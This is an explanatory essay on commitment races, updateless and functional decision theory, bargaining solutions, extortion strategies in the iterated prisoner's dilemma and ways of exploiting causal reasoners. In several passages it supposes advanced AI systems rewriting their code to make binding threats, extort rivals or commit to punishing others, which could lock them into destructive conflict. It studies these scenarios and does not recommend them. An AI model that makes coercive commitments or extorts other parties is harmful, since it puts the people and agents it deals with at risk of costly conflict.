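Finding out the other agent's demand before choosing helps if that demand is already fixed. The agent can answer 40 with 60 and 60 with 40, which gives it 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 on average, compared with 54 for demanding 60 blindly. But if the other agent foresees that this one will look and adapt, it can safely demand 60, and the agent that looks gets 40. An agent that others can predict may therefore prefer not to look.

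The gamble is less attractive when agents can also make a moderate demand. Suppose each agent can demand 50, which is compatible with the other agent demanding 50 or 40. Demanding 60 then beats demanding 50 only if agents that demand 40 are more than five times as common as agents that demand 50. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be unusual because more partners will accept a fair demand. He doubts that this rules out conflict, because AI systems with values very unlike ours might think the possible gains from exploiting others are worth the risk.

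### What counts as first

An agent commits first, in Kokotajlo's sense, if the other agent's choice depends on its commitment and not vice versa, regardless of which agent acts earlier in time. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace while making its own choices, and at every stage it submits to whatever commitments it has learned of so far.

Suppose Alice thinks about bargaining for one minute, binds herself to demand 60 and never reconsiders. Bob lived a thousand years earlier. He spent decades working out what distant agents like Alice would do, concluded that she would demand 60, and settled for 40. Alice still counts as committing first, because Bob based his choice on his prediction of hers.

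On this account, thinking can be harmful. Each further step in Bob's reasoning might reveal a commitment he would have been better off not knowing about. Acausal bargaining adds to the pressure because other parties may be modelling his thoughts and acting on what they find, so he can't bluff.

An agent also has good reasons to keep thinking, since a hasty commitment may be a bad one. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass, which lets a pot grow, or to end the game and keep the larger share. Both do well if they keep passing, but each does slightly better by stopping just before the other would. Similarly, all agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

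### Two definitions of bullying

Agents can get into a destructive fight this way even if none wants to exploit anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about commitment races and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and are locked into all-out war.

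The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable accounts of a fair deal. The Nash solution is the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. They agree in simple cases but can differ in others. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 units and the second can use only 50 of them. The Nash solution gives each system 50, for a product of 2,500. The maximum gains are 100 and 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each system two thirds of its maximum, or about 67 and 33.

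If the first system has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, they claim about 117 units between them. The first claims 67 but would get only 50 under the Nash solution, and the second claims 50 but would get only 33 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Each therefore treats the other's claim as bullying, which it has bound itself to punish.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems could make bad commitments, because the race rewards them for committing before they have thought enough to see the problem coming. They might be wiser than people in most respects but not yet wise about bargaining when they commit. He once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad that he had been unable to make the resolution binding. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly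 if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

Another objection is that people seldom make brutal threats or fight costly battles, so perhaps advanced AI systems won't either. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself far more easily than people can, by altering its code. Some systems might be harder to retaliate against than any human. They might also have less reason to protect their reputations, if they didn't expect to live among powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. And people do make such threats and fight such battles when no government restrains them.

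He also considers the possibility that any system foolish enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept many other silly arguments for acting at once, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. He was certain that the stakes justified much more thought, but not that commitment races were a serious problem. Researchers are still looking for remedies. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that AI systems able to make credible commitments could lock in incompatible demands.

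### Whether updatelessness ends the race

An updateless (UDT) agent seems to have no reason to hurry. It does whatever it would have been best to commit to at the outset, so it can learn all it wants and still act as if it had bound itself before anyone else. Yudkowsky defended roughly this view in a comment on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He wrote that for an updateless agent, learning is just reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it should "never need to remain ignorant of anything".

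Soto agreed that such an agent can safely learn things. His concern was whether its actions should depend on what it learns. In the example above, an updateless agent could adopt either of these policies:

- Demand 60 whatever it learns.
- Demand 40 if the other agent has bound itself to 60, and otherwise demand 60.

Suppose its prior (its beliefs before it learned anything) gives a 90% chance that the other agent will adapt to its policy and a 10% chance that the other has already bound itself to 60. The first policy is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. The second is worth only 40, because an agent that foresees it will bind itself to 60 and wait for the other to back down. The updateless agent therefore chooses the first policy. If it meets another updateless agent with the same prior, both get nothing, even if each has read the other's policy in full, because each decided in advance not to respond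 to what it learns.

An agent that updated would at least have demanded 40 once it learned of the other's commitment. Soto argues that no rule can tell an agent which information to act on without relying on its prior beliefs about other agents. An agent that responds to more of what it learns avoids more conflicts but is easier to exploit.

DiGiovanni separates two worries about commitment races. One is that agents will make foolish commitments because they failed to consider something, though he grants that a suitable form of updatelessness might prevent this. The other is that agents have an incentive to ignore each other's demands. If two updateless agents both ignore the other's demands, they are in effect playing Chicken simultaneously, and each has a reason to drive straight if its prior makes it confident that the other will swerve.

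They could avoid the crash if each knew that the other had the same prior and reasoned in the same way. Each would then be facing its twin, so if one demanded 60, both would. But their priors may not match. DiGiovanni argues that endorsing the same decision theory isn't enough either, because they may still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts in their calculations.

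He also questions whether an updateless agent could benefit from its commitments. Ordinary updating works well in almost every situation, so others may assume that an agent will update unless they have strong evidence that it won't. If an updateless agent can't prove that it is updateless, it will drive straight at someone who expects it to swerve.

Demski's objections in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* are more general. UDT has the advantage against agents that update, because it can bully them or make itself impossible to bully, and they have to respond as best they can. Demski describes two UDT agents as running "a race to make the most uninformed decision". They must choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Agents following other theories may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can use past experience to guess what the other will do.

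The race also makes the decision harder. A UDT agent chooses a whole policy, which is more complicated than choosing a single act, and it has less time to do so because it wants to choose early enough for others to take its policy into account. No real agent can work out all the consequences of its beliefs at once, and Demski regards thinking longer as a kind of updating. An agent that refused to update in this sense would have to choose its policy while its beliefs were still very poor.

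Some moral theories ask people to choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out to be. A similar idea supported the earlier argument that agents would reject threats if they didn't know which side they would be on. Demski asks how everyone could get behind the same veil. People's beliefs are fairly similar because they have lived in the same world for a long time and learned a lot about it. If they set aside everything they have learned, they have no reason to expect others to start from the same place. He thinks agents might do better if they used what they had learned to construct a suitable veil, though he isn't sure this would help them coordinate.

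A commenter on Soto's essay proposed a compromise, in which an agent ignores what it observes when it evaluates policies but uses everything it works out by reasoning. Such an agent would never have reason to avoid thinking. If it worked out that a distant party had committed to 60, it would settle for 40. Soto replied that other agents might not adopt the same rule, and could profit from those that did. The commenter was willing to give up some value to avoid the problems caused by ignoring one's own reasoning.

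### Keeping an open mind

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) deals with commitments an agent makes before it has thought of every relevant possibility. In the paper's version of Chicken, Alice faces a predictor who forecasts her policy and then moves first. She loses nothing if he swerves and she drives straight, 1 if he drives straight and she swerves, and 10 if they crash. A normal predictor adapts to her policy, like the sender in Mechanical Blackmail. He swerves if her policy is always to drive straight, and drives straight if she would swerve in response.

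But she might be facing a "crazy" predictor, who drives straight whatever he expects her to do. If she gives this a prior probability of c, she loses 10c on average by always driving straight and 1 by being willing to swerve. She should therefore be willing to swerve if c is above 10%.

Now suppose Alice commits to driving straight because crazy predictors have never occurred to her. She then sees the predictor driving straight at her, and only then thinks that he might be crazy. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan and may crash. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start, and switches to the policy that would have been best with that prior. If Alice decides that she should have put c at one half, she would have lost 5 on average by always driving straight, so she swerves and loses 1. She is still updateless, because she evaluates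 her policies from the beginning of the game and doesn't treat his move as evidence about which predictor she is facing.

In a comment on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), one of the idea's originators explained that an agent could also revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors.

An open-minded agent is easier to exploit. A normal predictor who knows how Alice thinks can drive straight to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues also describe an agent that refuses to revise its policy whenever revising would make it exploitable in this way, but this agent crashes into a crazy predictor. They show that no agent can always avoid exploitation and also always follow the policy that looks best from its improved prior. They prefer an agent that always follows that policy,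 even though this allows some exploitation.

Open-mindedness could prevent the war in Kokotajlo's story if the war began with an oversight. A system that committed to the Nash solution because it had never heard of the alternative could reconsider when it learned that fair-minded agents might follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But open-mindedness would not help the agents that each demanded 60, because each knew from the start that the other might do the same and thought this unlikely enough to take the risk.

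An open-minded agent might also want to switch to a fixed policy. Macé and colleagues mention that other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. If so, some of the pressure to commit early would remain.

### Committing before looking

In April 2025, a LessWrong post called *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that there is plenty of time to think ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It begins with a prosperous civilisation that simulates a hostile superintelligence out of curiosity. The simulated system warns the people running it that others like it exist elsewhere and will torture simulations of them unless they make paperclips. The author thinks the civilisation's mistake was to run the simulation before binding itself to refuse all such threats.

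On this view, a distant agent's commitment has no influence on anyone who hasn't looked at it. An agent shaped by something as complicated as evolution is very hard to simulate by accident, so others can easily avoid learning what it has committed to. Each side can think about its own commitment for as long as it likes, provided it finishes before simulating the other. The only other deadline is the point at which its decision has taken so much computing power that nobody else can simulate it.

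The two sides still have to commit without seeing each other's demands, but they can choose something between driving straight and swerving. The author proposes a rule for dividing a pie that limits the damage if they demand slightly too much. Suppose each side demands 51% and they begin with 50% each. Each side then destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each loss triggers a further penalty until both sides have 47%. If each had demanded 60% under the same rule, both would end up with 20%, which is still better than nothing.

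The second penalty is there to discourage greed. Without it, people would lose nothing by asking for too much. Someone who demanded 70% would still get 49% from a partner who had demanded 51%, and the full 70% from anyone who had asked for only 30%.

The author also addressed the agent that turns itself into "a rock with an ultimatum", something too simple to negotiate with. The author argued that real rocks have no power, and that if a more intelligent being had created one after making its own commitment, others were really negotiating with the creator. An agent can't win by becoming a rock if the others don't look at it until they have become rocks too, so it should choose an ultimatum likely to be compatible with theirs.

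A day after posting, the author had become less confident and gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because it required both sides to choose their commitments carefully without accidentally imagining each other accurately enough to become vulnerable to threats. Three days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent adds an exception to its commitment, so that it gives in to a rock that issued its ultimatum without knowing about the exception. When it meets such a rock, it gets 40 units instead of nothing. The exception can't encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes everyone who was influenced by it. Each agent therefore seems to gain by adding it. But if many agents do, those that commit without thinking about any of this will get 60, which restores the incentive to commit first.

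After this, the author no longer claimed that agents could escape outside influence just by not looking. The rule for dividing the pie might still keep a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster if both sides adopt it.

A commenter had suggested a different reason to refuse a rock's ultimatum. Refusing deters people from creating such rocks, provided they can foresee the refusal. Disguising a rock's origins doesn't help them for long, because once most rocks turn out to be former bullies, everyone will suspect all rocks. A commenter on Demski's essay made a similar case for crashing into an opponent who had deliberately become a madman to exploit UDT.

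The 2025 post's author conceded that the commenter's account might be better, but was not sure it would lead to fair outcomes. The account works only if a refusal can influence agents that may be much simpler than the refuser and unable to simulate it. The author at first thought this impossible, but then reasoned that a complex mind's decisions might be built from simpler algorithms, some of which a simpler agent might be able to imagine.

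## Whether a more sophisticated reasoner bargains better

In a commitment race, the party that thinks less about the other can do better, so intelligence may not help in bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

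One player is a person, and the other is an updateless (UDT) agent that can simulate her completely. She can't simulate the agent, but she has heard that it predicts very well, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since $1 is better than nothing. A program that prints 9 without any reasoning would do just as well against this agent, though two such programs would get nothing if they played each other. Soares and Fallenstein think something has gone wrong if greater predictive power can hurt the agent that has it.

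### Four abilities that affect a bargainer's share

Bargainers can differ in how well they predict others, how well others predict them, whether they can make binding commitments, and which decision rule they follow. All four could be called sophistication, but they affect a bargainer's share in different ways.

Skill at prediction helps if the other side's number is already settled. Suppose half of a player's opponents write 5 and half write 9. If he can't tell which is which, he does best by writing 5, which earns an average of $2.50. If he can tell, he answers 5 with 5 and 9 with 1, and earns an average of $3. But if his opponents know that he will do this, they all write 9 and he earns $1.

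A player's policy influences his opponents more when they can predict it, whether that helps or hurts him. If they can see that he will settle for whatever they leave him, they will leave him $1. If they can see that he will write 5 regardless, they can do no better than write 5 themselves. If he is just as firm but nobody can tell, they will treat him like an average stranger.

A player who can commit can write 9 and stick to it. Suppose he could always get $5 by proposing an even split. Writing 9 earns him $9 from opponents who back down and nothing from the rest, so it earns more on average if more than 5/9 of them, about 56%, would back down. Opponents have less reason to back down if they can't detect his commitment.

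The decision rule matters when two choices are connected without either causing the other. A player who follows functional decision theory (FDT) and faces an exact copy of himself knows that both will write the same number, so he writes 5. A player who follows causal decision theory (CDT) treats the copy's number as fixed. If he expects it to be 4, he writes 6, but the copy reasons the same way and both get nothing. Against a program that always prints 9, a player following either theory writes 1.

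### A better predictor that does worse

The same problem arises in a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. The predictor can't simulate the agent and relies on general knowledge of how such agents reason.

The agent runs its simulation and learns whether the opaque box is full. It then treats the contents as fixed regardless of its choice, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation would have treated the prediction as depending on its choice, taken only the opaque box, and left with $1 million.

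The agent could avoid this by ignoring the simulation's result, but the simplest formal versions of UDT have no step that would make it do so. These versions choose by searching for proofs about what each action leads to. In one of them, the agent takes both boxes when it has more time to search than the predictor but weaker axioms. It cannot prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, so for all it knows the forecast is wrong, and two-boxing is arguably reasonable. If the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has more time, the agent can prove that the box is full exactly when it takes one box, and it gets the million.

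A weak predictor can be reliable against this much stronger agent, which could work out the forecast and do the opposite, only because the agent's behaviour is easy to summarise. Similarly, the UDT agent in Slepnev's game predicts others very well, yet a person who knows almost nothing about how it works can predict that it will adapt.

### Extorting an opponent who adapts

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that adapting can also leave a player worse off in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains their proof that either player can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average scores by looking only at the previous round. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) quotes them describing this as "a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards".

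Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 points each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. An extorter wants her gain over the 1 point from mutual defection to be three times her opponent's. She can achieve this with the following strategy:

| Previous round | (Her score − 1) − 3 × (his score − 1) | Chance that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
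| Only he defected | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only she defected | 7 | 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0% |

Her chance of cooperating is 1 if she has just cooperated, or 0 if she has just defected, plus 1/26 of the number in the middle column. Over a long game she switches from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back, so the added amounts average zero. The numbers in the middle column must then average zero too, which makes her average gain three times his, whatever he does.

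If he always defects, both get 1 point per round. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, which gives him about 1.9 points per round and her about 3.7. If he keeps adjusting his play to raise his own score, he will therefore tend to drift towards always cooperating.

Press and Dyson contrasted this opponent with one who has a theory of mind, meaning that he models the extorter's strategy and can try to change it. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) describes what happens if the extorter "goes to lunch", leaving her strategy fixed. The game becomes an ultimatum, in which he can accept the smaller share or sabotage both scores. Always defecting lowers his score by 0.9 points per round and hers by 2.7. This may persuade her to play fairly if she is still paying attention, but if she isn't, he loses points without changing her strategy. Understanding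 the extortion therefore helps him only if she can still respond.

Hilbe and colleagues ran the first published laboratory test of the theory, in which people played against extortionate or generous programs. The extortionate programs should have scored higher, but the results seemed to contradict this. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) suggests that the subjects may have had too little opportunity to learn. Alternatively, they may have recognised an ultimatum and refused it.

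Extorters also do badly against each other. Two players using the strategy in the table eventually both defect and never cooperate again. According to *The Art of War*, Adami and Hintze found that strategies of Press and Dyson's type are generally unstable in evolving populations, but can be effective if players can identify their opponents and treat their own kind differently. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared 164 strategies and found that those that best resisted invaders used handshakes to recognise each other. Players with long memories and sophisticated behaviour also outperformed many simpler ones. But when *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments, no single strategy did well in every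 setting.

Extorters that keep learning can do better than fixed ones. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas lasting 100 rounds. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which it was facing. In a series of follow-up experiments:

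- A network trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best reply.
- The researchers froze this network and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it.
- They then trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating more, and both became more cooperative.

Networks that knew from the start whom they were facing, or that trained only against another learner, ended up defecting. Adapting therefore made the networks vulnerable to extortion, but it also let two extorters reach a good outcome. The repeated prisoner's dilemma makes this easier because it has an obvious fair outcome, which bargainers lack when they disagree about what is fair.

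### Commitment without cost

An agent may be able to get the benefits of commitment without binding itself. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) illustrates this with a case from Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and offers to take him to town for $1,000, payable on arrival. She can tell with 70% accuracy whether he will pay, and leaves him behind if she thinks he won't. Topper counts being left behind as a loss of $1,000,000.

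A CDT agent sees no reason to pay once he is in town. The driver foresees this 70% of the time and leaves him in the desert, so the agent loses $700,000 on average. An FDT agent would pay, and loses 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $300,700 on average. While still in the desert, the CDT agent would give up to $399,300 for a contract that forced him to pay later. The FDT agent does as well without a contract because the driver's forecast of what he will do works like a public commitment. He benefits less when the forecast is less accurate.

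Topper then ran simulations in which agents with different decision theories competed and the successful ones multiplied. In the first simulation, 10,000 agents played one-off prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs. Agents scored 7 each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator 1. A third of the agents followed FDT, a third always cooperated, and a third always defected, as CDT agents would. Before each game, the agents received a signal of their opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated only if the signal indicated another FDT agent.

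In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. They eventually dominated the population. They also took over from a large initial majority of CDT agents, as long as random mutations kept adding FDT agents. When the signal was at most 60% accurate, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. They began to gain an advantage at about 65% accuracy.

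The second simulation used a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and prizes of $10,000 and $1,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, FDT agents earn $9,910 on average and CDT agents $1,100, so FDT soon took over. This wouldn't persuade Schwarz, who accepts that one-boxers end up richer but still thinks they choose irrationally.

In the third simulation, agents tried to guess two thirds of the average of everyone's guesses. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper's CDT agents ignored one another when estimating the average, and he admits this made their behaviour rather shallow.

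The prisoner's dilemma simulation shows that agents do better when they recognise their own kind and cooperate with them. It doesn't show that an agent needs FDT to do this, since the CDT agents had no chance to make commitments that others could see. Topper also left out mimics, who would send the FDT signal and then defect. Against FDT agents, a mimic would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 on average, while FDT agents earn 6.7 from each other. Mimics would therefore spread unless the signal came from the decision procedure itself and was hard to fake.

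None of these games involves a threat or a dispute over how to divide something. Slepnev's game gives an idea of what might happen if one did. Suppose FDT agents share a population with stubborn agents who always write 9, and everyone can recognise everyone else's type. FDT agents write 5 against each other and 1 against stubborn agents. If a fraction d of the population is stubborn, the average earnings are:

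- Stubborn agents: 9 × (1 − d)
- FDT agents: d + 5 × (1 − d)

Stubborn agents earn more than FDT agents until they make up 80% of the population, when both types earn $1.80. In a population of only FDT agents, each would earn $5. If all FDT agents refused to give in, the stubborn agents would earn nothing and die out. But refusing costs an FDT agent $1 each time, and only later generations benefit, so an agent that cares only about its own earnings gives in.

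### Whether the weaker player should win

Yudkowsky doubts that correct reasoning could lead to results like these. He developed timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, because he did not believe that two perfectly rational and extremely intelligent agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He is similarly suspicious of any theory under which the first player to commit gets $9 and the other gets $1. He is especially suspicious if the player with less computing power is supposed to win, since a stronger reasoner can follow any policy that a weaker one can.

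Yudkowsky's alternative, which DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy, is for an agent to commit to asking for a fair share and to refuse more often the greedier the other side's demand is. Suppose an agent thinks $5 is fair and foresees that its opponent will write 9. The agent writes 1 slightly less than 5/9 of the time and otherwise writes 5. The opponent then averages just under $5, so it gains nothing by being greedy. Yudkowsky later said that he was describing properties a solution should have and didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem.

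DiGiovanni objects that the Fair Policy deters only opponents who choose their demands in response to it. An agent adopts the policy to avoid tailoring its own demands to those of others, but others may reason the same way and commit to unfair demands. In his view, greater capability should help agents solve problems that come from nature, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but bargaining problems come from other agents, who may be becoming more capable too.

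For the same reason, there may be no single best bargaining method that all capable agents would discover. How well a method works depends on whom the agent meets. An agent that has mostly dealt with partners who back down will learn to write 9, while one that has mostly dealt with fair partners will learn to write 5. If these two agents meet, they both get nothing, even though each learned the right lesson from its own experience.

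Two agents can follow the same decision theory and still see a bargaining problem differently, so sharing a theory doesn't solve it. An agent may even want to reason differently from its opponent. If two agents' choices are closely linked, neither can demand more without the other doing the same. An agent therefore has an incentive to break the link if it can and is confident that the other will concede.

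The commenter interstice suggested leaving such problems to future AI systems, which should be good at solving them. DiGiovanni answered that the problems are subtle and unlike most of what a general intelligence would have practised, and that AI systems might face high-stakes bargaining before they are good at it. He still expects smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he doesn't think the usual arguments justify much confidence.

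### Whether competition favours acausal theories

interstice argued that if CDT agents gain by committing to act like FDT agents, then competition favours acausal theories. DiGiovanni replied that competition favours agents whom others treat well after observing them, not agents who do what would have helped them if others had been able to observe them. Suppose 60% of opponents would back down from a demand for 9, so writing 9 earns $5.40 on average. An agent that privately resolves to write 5 earns at most $5, and gets nothing in return for its restraint if nobody learns of it in time.

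DiGiovanni's other example, a one-off counterfactual mugging, is less convincing. An agent that pays after seeing tails loses $100, but if many agents play the game, half of those willing to pay will see heads and win $10,000. Those willing to pay would therefore be richer on average, even if none of them could commit beforehand.

Competition can favour acausal theories only if Newcomb-like problems are common enough to matter. Nate Soares, one of FDT's creators, has argued that they are everywhere, because people constantly reveal how they make decisions. Topper makes a similar point about poker, where players try to read each other's intentions from their faces. DiGiovanni thinks these cases mostly involve ordinary causation. A job candidate who resolves to be bold will look more confident in the interview because of that resolution. If he arrives without it, he can't erase a shy first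 impression by acting boldly later.

The kind of selection matters too. In Topper's simulations, selection acted on whole dispositions, and the predictor responded to each agent's disposition. Reinforcement learning usually rewards individual actions instead. DiGiovanni cites a result by Bell and colleagues (2021) that, under certain assumptions, agents that learn how much each action tends to earn can settle only on a policy that is still the best reply once the predictor expects it. One-boxing fails this test, because when the box is reliably full, taking both boxes earns another $1,000.

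Scott Garrabrant described how learning could undermine cooperation in a similar way. Suppose an evidential (EDT) agent plays repeated prisoner's dilemmas against an opponent that tries to predict and imitate it. The agent cooperates at first but occasionally defects at random to find out what happens. The opponent can't predict these random defections and keeps cooperating. Defecting therefore seems to work better, and the agent does it more often. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, but the agent never connects the opponent's change with its own.

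### Agents that rewrite their own decision theory

An agent that starts with a poor decision theory might be able to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory to recommend its own use, but CDT advises agents to stop using it for future dilemmas. They joke about people hiding decision theory textbooks from their loved ones, in case they adopt the "correct" theory and do worse.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that CDT agents only partly correct themselves. Suppose someone is about to copy a CDT agent, which will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If it misses this chance and gets another after the copying, it will leave itself unchanged, because the change would no longer affect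 the copy. Both will then defect and get 1.

A CDT agent that rewrites itself will therefore do well in problems that begin after the rewrite but badly in those that began before it. It remains vulnerable to anyone who has a copy of its original code, like the researcher with the virus. A rival might also have committed, before the rewrite, to start a war with any descendant of a CDT agent that refused to hand over 99% of its resources. This danger may not be unique to CDT. The rival could make the same threat to the descendants of UDT agents, who might also give in if they could verify that the commitment was already fixed.

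Chris Leong, another commenter on DiGiovanni's essay, guessed that people who expect advanced AI systems to follow FDT mostly expect them to adopt it by rewriting themselves. Vladimir Nesov doubted that such systems would start out clearly committed to CDT, so an acausal theory might be the first one they settle on.

A CDT agent might also be able to behave differently by changing its beliefs about where it is, while keeping the same decision theory. If it thinks it may be the predictor's simulation, it has a causal reason to take one box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether such beliefs could justify, in CDT's own terms, the policy that looks best in advance.

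### When each ability helps

Suppose a strong predictor plays Slepnev's game against many opponents. She can either adapt to each number she foresees or write 5 every time. Both policies earn $5 from opponents who always write 5. Some opponents are stubborn and write 9 whatever they expect her to do, so she earns $1 from them by adapting and nothing by writing 5. Others are opportunists, who write 9 if they expect her to adapt and 5 if they don't. She earns $1 from them by adapting and $5 by writing 5. Adapting is therefore better only if stubborn opponents outnumber opportunists by more than four to one.

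The Fair Policy is better than always writing 5 because it earns about 55 cents from each stubborn opponent and still discourages the opportunists. Adapting beats the Fair Policy only if stubborn opponents outnumber opportunists by about nine to one.

These figures assume that the opportunists can tell which policy she follows. If they know only that she is a strong predictor, they may write 9 whatever she has resolved to do, because they expect her to adapt. She would then do better if they thought she couldn't predict them at all. She needs a way to show them her policy, such as a commitment they can verify. If she follows FDT and they are good enough at predicting her reasoning, she doesn't need a separate commitment.

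None of this helps against an opponent who fixed his number without considering hers. If his number is low enough, she can get a good share by predicting it. If it is 9, she can get at most $1, and if she has already committed to writing 9 too, both get nothing, however intelligent they are.

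## Exploiting a reasoner without threatening it

An agent can lose money to a good predictor without any threat or hard bargaining, because its decision rule may lead it to accept a bad deal. The EDT homeowner in XOR Blackmail loses $1,000 this way. CDT agents refuse to pay in that case, but they can be exploited in others.

### Selling boxes to a causal reasoner

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two closed boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all of this.

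The box the buyer chooses contains $3 only if the seller predicted his choice wrongly, which has a 25% chance of happening. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. He pays $1 for it, so on average he loses 25 cents and she gains 25 cents. EDT and FDT agents decline both boxes and lose nothing.

A CDT buyer reasons that the money is already in place. The seller can't have expected him to buy both boxes, so she must have filled at least one. His probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 50% or higher. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so he buys it. Once he has chosen, he realises that she probably foresaw his choice and left that box empty.

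The seller can make the loss certain by adding one step. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer cannot commit to declining the boxes on Tuesday, and he expects to buy one and lose 25 cents on average. He therefore pays the 20 cents, even though declining the boxes would cost him nothing.

The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer still thinks one box is worth at least $1.05, but the seller pays out only 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents, on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

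### How defenders of CDT reply

The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the toss, he finds the money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But suppose she empties both boxes whenever she sees him reach for the coin. He would then lose money by tossing it, so he goes back to choosing without it. A computer program may have no source of randomness that others can't predict, and anyone with its code could work out what it will do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists a related scheme for draining money from CDT agents as one weakness an adversary could look for in an advanced AI system.

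Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On his version of CDT, an option is acceptable only if it still looks best when the agent is about to take it. Buying either box fails this test. So does declining, because an agent who is about to decline should expect both boxes to be full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit and does better than an EDT agent. If she can foresee it, no option is stable. Schwarz thinks declining is intuitively better than buying even then, but he could understand someone who said that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On that view, rationality would not require a predictable buyer to keep his money.

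Risk aversion offers some protection. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) discusses a similar case in which the agent can take one of two boxes or an envelope known to contain $40. The boxes hold $100 between them. A predictor has put it all in the box she expects the agent to leave, or split it evenly if she expects the agent to take the envelope. An ordinary CDT agent always values at least one box at $50 or more, and so rejects the envelope. Solomon shows that a risk-averse CDT agent can prefer it. In his example, the agent squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so a 50% chance counts as 25%.

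If the buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's case did the same, an even chance of $3 would be worth only 75 cents to him. He would decline unless he was more than about 58% sure that a particular box was full. But the seller could respond by putting $5 in the boxes instead of $3. An even chance of $5 is worth $1.25 to him, so he would buy, and if she predicts correctly 90% of the time, she pays out only 50 cents on average. His risk aversion means she has to predict him more accurately, but she can still make a profit.

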